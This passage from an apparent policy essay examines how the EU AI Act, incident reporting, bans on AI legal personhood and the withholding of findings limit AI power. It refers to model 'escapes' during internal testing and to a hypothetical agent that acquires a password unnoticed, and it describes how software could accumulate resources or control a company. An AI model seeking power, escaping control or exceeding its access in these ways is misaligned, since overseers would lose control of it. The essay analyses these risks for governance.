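The Commission has a better argument from the meaning of "placing on the market". Under its *General FAQ*, the phrase covers internal uses that are essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. The Commission told MLex that internal use, such as the companies' testing, might qualify, and that it would assess each incident separately. It also told Soares that developers' duties apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with the main training run.

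Pistillo reaches the same conclusion through a more technical argument. To be useful inside a company, a model needs tools, computing power and permissions, and the company provides these by building the model into a larger system. Under Recital 97 of the Act, a developer that puts such a system into service has also placed the model on the market. The opposing argument is that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or prototyping before release.

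Pistillo's argument seems strong for a model that writes a company's production code every day, since the company uses it much as a customer would, but weaker for a model that has only run in tests. The Commission might not need to settle this in the Hugging Face case, because only one of the two models was an unreleased research model. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, likewise argues that OpenAI had to report this incident, but developers may not have to report future ones.

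Soares's article also shows that if the exemption covers escapes, the Act's capability threshold takes effect much later than it appears to, because a model could have passed 10²⁵ operations months before the duties began. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that the risk doesn't begin when a developer makes a model public: "It materializes with technological availability." California's SB 53, as quoted by Pistillo, avoids this problem by explicitly requiring large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from the "internal use" of their frontier models.

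Incident reporting has a similar weakness. The code of practice sets a deadline of five days for reporting a cybersecurity breach and fifteen for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The Next Web observes that no deadline clearly applies when a model does something unintended that causes no measurable harm. An agent that acquired a password and never used it would have gained power without triggering a reporting deadline.

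Scannell said that the AI Office can't restrict models on the European market and that fines are its strongest tool, while Soares reports that since August the office can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A recall would do little about a model that nobody could buy. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, suggested that regulators could instead require a company to limit its models' internet access until it fixes the safety problems. Regulators would then be controlling what a model may do under a law that applies because of the model's capability.

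As of 6 December 2026, the Commission had not opened formal investigations. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that proceedings could begin that month or slip to January, and that a company that broke the rules could be fined up to 3% of its yearly sales. People familiar with the matter said the incidents might count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, despite the exemption. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies.

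### Legal personhood

Legislators can also limit an AI system's power by denying it legal standing, so that it cannot own property or owe debts. When the model in deployment C orders gloves, the hospitals own them and owe the money. The model can gain resources only by getting people or companies to hold them on its behalf or let it use them.

Some American states have passed laws against legal personhood for AI. Idaho ruled it out for AI, animals and natural features in 2022, and Utah prohibited its government bodies from recognising AI as a legal person in 2024. Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, would also stop AI systems from owning property or managing companies. In 2017, the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots, but the EU has not created one.

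Laws like these restrict ownership much more than they restrict effective power. Nearly all American states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which software can form a binding contract for its user even if no person reviewed the terms. A model could therefore commit a hospital group to 400 million euros of purchases without being a legal person. Law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that existing American company law might let software control a company that has no human members. If a court accepted this, the company would legally own the assets and the software would make the company's decisions.

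Denying AI systems legal personhood keeps a person or company responsible, so an injured supplier has somebody to sue. *How to Count AIs* proposes a corporation for AI agents, which could make it easier to identify the system behind a transaction and collect money from it. But the corporation would also give the system a lawful way to build up wealth. A legislature could limit this danger by capping what the corporation may hold and requiring a human director who can shut it down.

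### Withholding models and methods

A developer can also leave its model's capability unchanged and restrict what others can do with the model or its findings. It might offer the model only to selected customers, or keep a dangerous discovery secret. For example, the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (5 December 2026) reports that each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government first, named no algorithms and withheld their methods.

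The statement described no immediate threat to the public and said that the newer US post-quantum standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers, were unaffected. Both companies brought forward their own adoption of those standards to the first half of 2027. Keeping the methods secret gives banks and hospitals time to do the same. If the companies had published the methods, anyone able to follow the mathematics could have used them, however weak their own AI models were.

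A withheld method still gives power to those who have it. The two companies and the officials they briefed may be able to do things that nobody else can, and their advantage is larger because so few people share it. Outsiders also have to trust the companies' account of a danger they can't examine. Publishing the method would have spread the power more evenly, but thieves would have gained it along with researchers.

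Secrecy is also unlikely to last. Since two companies found weaknesses independently, a third with a similar model could probably find them too, and it might not tell anyone. The protection from the delay depends on whether the owners of vulnerable systems replace their cryptography before that happens. Many will have to replace it without knowing exactly which part is weak.
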